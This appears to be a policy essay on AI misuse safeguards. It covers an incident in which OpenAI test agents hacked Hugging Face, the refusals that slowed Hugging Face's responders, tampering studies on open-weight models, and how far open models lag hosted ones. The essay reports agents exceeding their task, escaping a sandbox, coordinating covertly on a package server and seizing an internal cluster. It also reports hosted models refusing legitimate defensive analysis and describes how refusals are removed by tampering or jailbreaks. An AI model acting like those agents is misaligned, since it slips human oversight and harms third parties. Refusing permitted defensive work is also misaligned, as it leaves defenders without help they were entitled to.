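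OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, but some trained restraint remained. One agent looked at the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused treated the message as authorisation. Training alone stopped some agents, but not reliably once others urged them on.

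GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others read or copied protected data. OpenAI first described the model mainly responsible as a more capable "pre-release model", but said a week later that it was an internal prototype never intended for release. Such a model may never reach the stage at which a provider adds the safeguards it uses for public models, but this one still did damage outside the company.

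Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI paused a separate pre-release model after it escaped its sandbox that summer and posted to GitHub.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity on its internal network. By then agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

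Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check. Two of the three work for the evaluation group METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days working at OpenAI's offices and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower remit, from 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning signs in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

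### Whether the public safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have caught the activity. In its evaluations, the classifiers flagged high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI replayed. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

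That last claim needs the most caution. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident during its investigation. A monitor that benefited from that work should do well on the same incident but may do worse on the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff got an alert, worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board, and let the run continue.

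The other results are more persuasive because they concern tools that OpenAI already offered to customers. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they measure whether safeguards catch a model that strays from its task. A person deliberately trying to get past a filter will adapt to it, as the testers who found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 did.

The incident shows that a provider can have useful safeguards and leave them off some of its own most dangerous work. It is poor evidence that safeguards on public services fail, because OpenAI had not applied those safeguards. It also doesn't support the objection about substitutes, because no human attacker was refused by one model and moved to another.

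OpenAI has since extended some of its safeguards to its internal use of models. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also tightening the sandboxes and cutting their internet access. These measures still allow tests without blocking classifiers in place, so the safety of those tests will depend on the isolation and on how quickly people respond.

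### The refusals to Hugging Face's responders

Safeguards on public services did affect the incident in one way, by hindering the victim's investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attacker. The company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. That meant submitting large amounts of genuine attack code, and the hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests.

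The disclosure doesn't name the models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that Hugging Face identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, where such work would usually take days.

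Hugging Face called this an asymmetry because the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while hosted services' policies obstructed its own investigation. It assumed at the time that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack actually came from a provider's own models during a test. The asymmetry was real, but this case can't show how often criminals get the same freedom by downloading a model.

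The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This is a notable concession, because its business is built around sharing open models and it has an interest in people concluding that they need one. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide published on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) urges security teams to act on the experience by preparing their own open model in advance.

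Hugging Face was not the only team to meet these refusals. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the newsletter's letter-writer says he asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of his team's own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other attempt led to an offer of a less capable model. Two anecdotes are too few to estimate a refusal rate, and Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. The section on whether safeguards prevent harm covers how refusals hinder defenders more widely.

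The switch to GLM-5.2 shows that an adequate substitute existed for this task in July 2026, at least for a team with skilled engineers and its own hardware. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have carried out the attack. Commey makes this distinction in his model, where a substitute may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out an autonomous break-in or reconstruct one afterwards.

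Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if it had been approved for vetted access in time. OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme only after the attack, and the models that refused were Anthropic's, so a defender may need approval from more than one provider. The agents did most of their damage over one weekend, which leaves a defender little time to apply once an attack has begun. Even with approval, the responders would have had to send live credentials to an outside company during the breach.

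## What remains of safeguards once model weights are published

When Hugging Face's responders ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, its developer, Z.ai, could not see what they typed or cut off their access. This suited Hugging Face, which was trying to keep stolen credentials private, but Z.ai would be equally unable to monitor or cut off a criminal group that downloaded the same weights.

### Monitoring, bans, fixes and recall

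Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor, filter or ban the people who run their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says it is also hard to find out how far an open-weight model has spread or what people do with it. When Anthropic became suspicious of the smallpox-related grant application, it could trace the logins to other accounts, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to wait for a report from a victim, the police or a researcher.

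People who make sexual abuse images of children already use open-weight models. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. The charity found that offenders prefer open models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where there is little chance of anyone moderating or detecting the content.

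The developer also loses the ability to fix mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. When testers find a new jailbreak in a hosted model, the provider can change its filters for every user at once. For a downloaded model, the developer has to release a new file, and anyone who likes the flaw can keep the old one. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer can still slow the spread of a bad model by halting downloads, or try to make it obsolete by releasing a safer replacement. That should work on people who simply want a good model,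 but not on people who want the unsafe one.

A developer can use the safeguards of a hosted model until it publishes the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. Meanwhile, it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the controls before release as "temporary guardrails", in contrast to the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of hacking.

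With a two-week head start and the same average waits as in the earlier example from Commey's model (just over a year for attackers, six months for defenders), a defender has only about a 7% chance of finishing before both the attackers and the public release. The chance is about 62% for defenders who need two weeks on average. A delay like Z.ai's therefore mainly helps defenders who can act almost immediately, though it also gives the developer a last chance to find a problem and cancel the release.

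### How well refusals survive tampering

A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse certain requests, but users can remove it. That training may still deter casual users. The best evidence on how well it holds up against people willing to modify the model comes from a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated a developer adapting a model for harmless work, but most imitated someone trying to remove its refusals. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit matters because tampering can leave a model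 willing to answer anything but too damaged to be useful. Without the limit, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

The researchers scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The worst scores for models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defences were between 0.86 and 0.90. Adapting models for harmless purposes also weakened their refusals, so a company can lose them without meaning to.

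Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Most of the hardening made little difference. The most effective version lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it was a much poorer model to begin with, scoring about 18% on the general test compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Defences did better against weaker attacks. In one such test, a carefully tuned defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defences failed against the full-strength attack, so for now they might stop someone with little data or patience, but not someone with more of either.

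Developers of defences against retraining often report that these withstand training on thousands of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best of them withstand only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, when other teams attack them.

An important limit of the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* is that the 21 "leading" models are all small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 320 billion for GLM-5.3. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect refusals. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None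 of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter control of such models, but its result agrees with what the independent researchers found on smaller ones.

The other limit is that the harmfulness score measures whether an answer complies with the request and is convincing, not whether its instructions would work. A model that never learned how to do something can't help much, even if it complies. Hossain and colleagues did not test defences that rely on a model lacking the relevant knowledge.

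### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data before training starts. Someone who later removes the model's refusals gets a model that complies with their requests but lacks the knowledge they wanted, unless they train that knowledge back in.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing enough words from a list of biological terms, which cut about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, including many harmless ones. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but knew far less about topics related to biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words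 or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand.

However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this retraining would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes that someone already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. Meeting those conditions is probably harder for a novice than paying for the computing, but it would be much easier for a state laboratory.

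The cost might be higher for a frontier model. The 300 million tokens were about 0.06% of the tokens O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model. If the same share applied to a model that cost $50 million to train, undoing the filter would cost nearly $30,000. Nobody has tested this on a model of that size, and researchers disagree about whether the share rises or falls as models grow.

Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and the usual safeguard is to filter the training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, while their performance on other proteins barely changed.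 Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

The newest approach suppresses unwanted knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reports training models on filtered text while regularly adjusting them to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At about one billion parameters, it took 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. This twentyfold advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better at larger sizes. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, or roughly the length of 15 books, which isn't yet enough to stop an organised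 group.

Filtering training data leaves gaps that stronger suppression won't close. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for general behaviour such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether it can work for hacking, where the skills needed to find and fix flaws are largely those needed to exploit them. Filtering is therefore a more promising safeguard against the worst biological misuse than against ordinary cybercrime.

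### Ready-made models without safeguards

People who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified and shared. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in the newsletter Transformer) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

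The number of these models has risen strikingly since 2024, but the totals are rough. Casper had already found about 7,000 models in November 2025 by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated", so the count depends on the search terms. It can include several versions of the same model, and it doesn't show how many people use them or why. NPR found only anecdotes about use, including one in which someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building.

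Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with all three, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader's other models with refusals removed were still available, including another GLM-5.3. A version from different creators was also still available. They describe it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claim that it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it removed one and not the others.

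If the platform judges models by their advertised purpose, uploaders can comply by changing the name and description, which leaves the model just as capable. Banning every model without refusals would be more consistent, but it would remove models that people use lawfully. Police can use them to simulate terrorist attacks, for example, and security researchers use them to test defences. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the foundations for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

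Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Taking down such a model makes it harder to find, which might matter to someone with little skill, but it doesn't delete the copies people already have.

### Hardware and rented access

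Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes (AMD, 2026). On its Kimi website, Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Few people own even one accelerator of the kind it needs.

The 64 is a recommendation for running the model efficiently, not a minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, gives instructions for running it on eight of the latest Nvidia or AMD chips. AMD tested the model on a single machine with eight of its own chips. Eight such chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole file. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded gang could rent such a machine.

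Smaller models need much less hardware. Google's Gemma 4 26B, for example, fits on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory when compressed, according to GMI Cloud's *which gpu clouds support kimi k2 and the latest open source llms*. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that people can now run models without guardrails on a $400 laptop. Hardware therefore limits who can privately run the most capable open models but not modest ones.

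Someone without the hardware to run the model can pay a host, a company that runs it for them and can apply its own filters, logging and bans. Moonshot is the host when people use Kimi K3 through its own app or API. Each host chooses which safeguards to apply, and a customer banned by one can use the same model through another, whereas someone banned from Claude has to regain access to Claude or use a different model.

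A company that hosts a model can choose which restrictions to keep. The start-up Abliteration rents out a version of GLM-5.3 without the built-in refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The service still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, but the company promotes it for offensive hacking work. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company offers business customers audit logs and custom rules, and promises not to retain data by default. The logs and rules help an employer supervise its staff but do little when the customer is planning a crime.

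Renting a bare machine and installing the model on it restores even fewer safeguards. The cloud company knows who is paying but normally has no reason to read the prompts.

### What openness is good for

Publishing model weights has benefits that have to be weighed against the loss of safeguards. One is privacy, which mattered to Hugging Face's responders and matters to hospitals and law firms with confidential files.

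Local control has benefits beyond privacy. An organisation that holds the weights can adapt the model to its own language or specialism and keep using the same version for years. No provider can withdraw the model, suddenly change its behaviour or raise its price, and it keeps working when a provider's service fails. Commey also lists competition and the ability to audit a model as benefits, and notes that restricting access can create problems of its own, such as surveillance and dependency.

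Outside researchers often need a model's weights to scrutinize it. Casper and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of all 21 models they studied to find out how easily the models' refusals could be removed. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the study's researchers, described its results as sobering but still called open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability."

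Open models also have a political justification. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". His argument is somewhat weaker because most individuals still lack the hardware to run the strongest open models. But these models are within reach of universities, small companies and the governments of poorer countries, which would otherwise depend on a few foreign providers.

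Most of these benefits exist because nobody stands between the user and the model, which is also why the safeguards disappear. A developer can't publish weights that keep a hospital's use private but leave a gang's use visible. It can choose which models to publish, though, and not all the benefits depend on publishing the most dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a lot about tampering from an eight-billion-parameter model, and a hospital that wants to summarise patient records doesn't need a model that excels at breaking into computers. Concerns about concentrated power are harder to address this way, because people outside the big companies would need models that are nearly as good.

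### The criminal group

The group in the earlier test case wants to find weak points in the systems of hundreds of small firms. In autumn 2026 it might well choose GLM-5.3, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders that spring.

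Z.ai can't see what the group does or close its account, and its two-week delay ended long ago. The group doesn't have to remove the refusals itself, since versions without them are available to download. Filtered training data is unlikely to stop the group either, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 160 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of Kimi K3's size, so one rented server can hold it. If the group used a hosted copy instead, the host might notice requests aimed at hundreds of unrelated firms, but the group can avoid this by paying for its own server.

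So almost nothing remains of the safeguards for this group, but that doesn't prove the model has made the group much more dangerous. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a tool that made serious attacks easy for everyone should have produced a visible case fairly soon. It is weaker evidence about gangs like this one, because a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, discovered and investigated, and a small firm whose files have been encrypted usually can't tell which model, if any, the attackers used.

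The weights are also available to firms and the people who maintain their computers, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems. But a small firm with no security staff is unlikely to run a 320-billion-parameter model to check its own network, so in practice it depends on its software suppliers to find flaws before attackers do and on someone to install the updates.

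## How soon open and rival models can replace a safeguarded one

The criminal group only needs a model that can find weak points in small firms' systems. GLM-5.3 can probably do that, even though hosted models are better at harder work. A refusal therefore delays the group only until a good enough replacement for that task appears, which may be well before any open model matches the refusing model overall.

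### What counts as an adequate substitute

An adequate substitute is a model good enough for the particular task a provider won't help with. In Commey's model, adequacy depends on the person as well as the task. The wait ends when a given actor can use the substitute, which for a model the size of Kimi K3 requires suitable machines as well as the model file. A state laboratory might be able to run it within days of its release, while a lone hacker might never be able to.

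How well GLM-5.3 can replace a safeguarded model depends on the task. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. In autumn 2026, someone refused help by Sol could have switched to GLM-5.3 and lost little capability if they wanted to find a flaw, but much more if they wanted a model to carry out a whole break-in.

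### How researchers measure the lag

Capability lag is the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers run both kinds of model on the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then count the days between the release of the first hosted model that scored at least as high as the open model and the release of the open model.

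*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lagged for releases from May 2024 to December 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had beaten Kimi. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model, so a figure taken on release day shows the lag at its lowest.

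The wait also depends on which models a user is willing to use. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, about three months further back than Kimi. A US agency that won't use Chinese models has to wait that much longer than a criminal who will.

Open models can stay the same number of months behind hosted models while the gap in ability grows. That gap is how much better the best hosted model is on a given day. Suppose hosted models gain two points a month on some index and open models trail by four months. The gap is eight points. If progress doubles to four points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 16 points, and someone forced to use an open model would give up twice as much ability.

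Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and it never built an attack that could run any program on the target. The strongest hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 on average, so Kimi K3 was no substitute for an attacker who needed such an exploit. But a large gap in ability can close quickly. About a month later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which exploited known browser flaws almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

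Lags for single models are also less exact than they look when given in days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its general index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score the previous November, which makes the lag at least five months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months. That lower score is within Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

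### The estimates

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI has a general index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* collects its estimates since 2025, including one from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, placed one Chinese model on a timeline of hosted models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has an interest in showing a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

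| Date | Source | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January | 4 months (8 points) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
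| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

All of these estimates fall between three and seven months. They differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The estimates also show no clear trend. AISI's range for hacking was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, and later fell to between four and seven months. Barry's later figure is at the top of the newer range, but he used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again.

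On AISI's 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. Still, the larger lag on the network fits the results for GLM-5.3, which did very well at finding single flaws on CyberGym but completed only three of Irregular's 13 longer attacks.

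The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, and someone running the weights on their own machines would pay a different amount. V4-Pro's low price also came with weaker performance on the long attack, where it did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

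### Reasons the real lag may be longer

Benchmark scores may overstate how well open models do real work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that hosted models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. It also argues that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark results, which help them raise money and win users.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the lag on unfamiliar work is longer than public scores imply. On a well-known public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private CAISI test, which no developer could have trained on, models rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. This doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public test's answers, because some of the difference may come from that test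 being too easy to separate strong models.

Companies also have hosted models that they haven't released. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before any public model did, which would make the true technical lead longer than he measured. This extra lead doesn't add to the time a safeguard gains. That time starts when customers get access, because the public can't misuse a model that only the company's staff can reach.

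### Reasons it may be shorter for a harmful task

The lag compares open models with the best hosted ones, but a target doesn't get harder to attack just because hosted models improve. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, XBOW, which makes automated security testing software, judged that GLM-5.2 was not another Mythos but would have counted as one six months earlier. By June 2026 GLM-5.2's hacking ability looked unremarkable because hosted models had improved, but that didn't make a firm that had not improved its defences since December any safer.

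Open models are already capable enough for some tasks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each, by working backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Anyone who wants to do this already has an adequate substitute, whether GLM-5.3 is two or seven months behind.

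Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the most capable hosted models. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two attempts for about the same chance. One success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate, and the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A company that watches its network would probably detect the attacker over 21 noisy failures, so retries help most against the poorly defended firms that the criminal group has in mind.

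The published scores also leave out refusals. The British and American testers switched off the hosted models' filters to measure capability, but the public gets the filtered versions. The non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did refuse most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. For someone Claude won't help, GLM-5.2 is already the more useful model.

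### A six-month example

Suppose a hosted model becomes able to help with some dangerous task in January, and an open model matches it in July. Each month 100 people ask the hosted model for this help, and its safeguards stop 90 of them.

From January to June, ten people a month get the help, or 60 in total. Without safeguards, 600 would have got it. The 540 people the provider refused can still use older models, textbooks or a hired expert, but none of these offers what the new model does.

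In July, the 90 people refused each month gain the option of using an open model. Suppose 30 of them download it and get it working, while 60 give up or fail. The number who get help rises from ten a month to 40, and the safeguard now stops 60 people a month instead of 90. If all 90 got the open model working, the safeguard would prevent nothing. People who raise the objection about substitutes assume that nearly all 90 would switch, and they often overlook the safeguard's effect before July. The open model also attracts people who never asked the hosted one, perhaps because they didn't want a company reading their messages. The provider's safeguards don't affect them before or after July.

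By July the provider will usually have a better model, with abilities that no open model will match until the following January. As long as hosted models keep improving and the lag holds, safeguards always cover about six months' worth of new abilities. How much this helps depends on the harm. It helps a lot if attackers and defenders are in a continuing race, because attackers without hosted models are always working with older tools. It helps less if the danger begins at a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known virus. Once an open model crosses that threshold, safeguards on later abilities can't reverse that, so the safeguard has only delayed access to the dangerous ability by six months.

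Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In July, AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview represented. In late August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly repeated that jump for browser exploits.

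### Distillation, theft and independent development

An attacker can get a substitute for a safeguarded model without waiting for a particular company to publish its weights. Commey lists several routes, including independent development, theft, training on a hosted model's outputs, and releases by competitors. He treats the time each route takes as a separate random variable and adds the routes' rates, since the attacker needs only one to work.

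When several developers are trying to catch up, their rates add, which makes the wait for the first much shorter. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful open-weight systems. Suppose each would take two years on average to match some dangerous ability and publish the result, and that their progress is independent. The average wait for the first would be 24 months divided by seven, or about three and a half months. The real wait would be longer, because the developers learn from the same papers and compete for the same chips, so their progress isn't independent. But the calculation shows why the lag can be short even if no single developer is fast, and why persuading one of them to hold back achieves little if the others carry on.

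In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. According to Interconnects, distillation helps Chinese companies keep up on benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and restricting it probably wouldn't decide the balance between open and hosted models. Alibaba took a related shortcut by using Claude to help build training environments for its own models.

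A provider's safeguards partly limit distillation. A filter that stops Claude from explaining how to make a pathogen also keeps that explanation out of the training data a rival collects from Claude, and banning the rival's accounts interrupts the collection. But the filter doesn't block requests that draw out general programming or planning skill, because they look like ordinary work. Much of a model's hacking ability comes from these general skills, so safeguards probably slow the spread of dangerous biological knowledge more than the spread of hacking ability.

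Someone who stole the weights would have the hosted model itself, with almost no lag. The estimates above count only public releases, so they wouldn't include a stolen copy that stayed secret. A government that stole the weights might therefore have a substitute months earlier than the published lag suggests.

States can also develop their own models. Interconnects points out that training a model near the frontier costs relatively little compared with running one for huge numbers of users. A government building a model for its own analysts must pay for training but not for serving the public, and it can decide what the model refuses.

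### Rival hosted services

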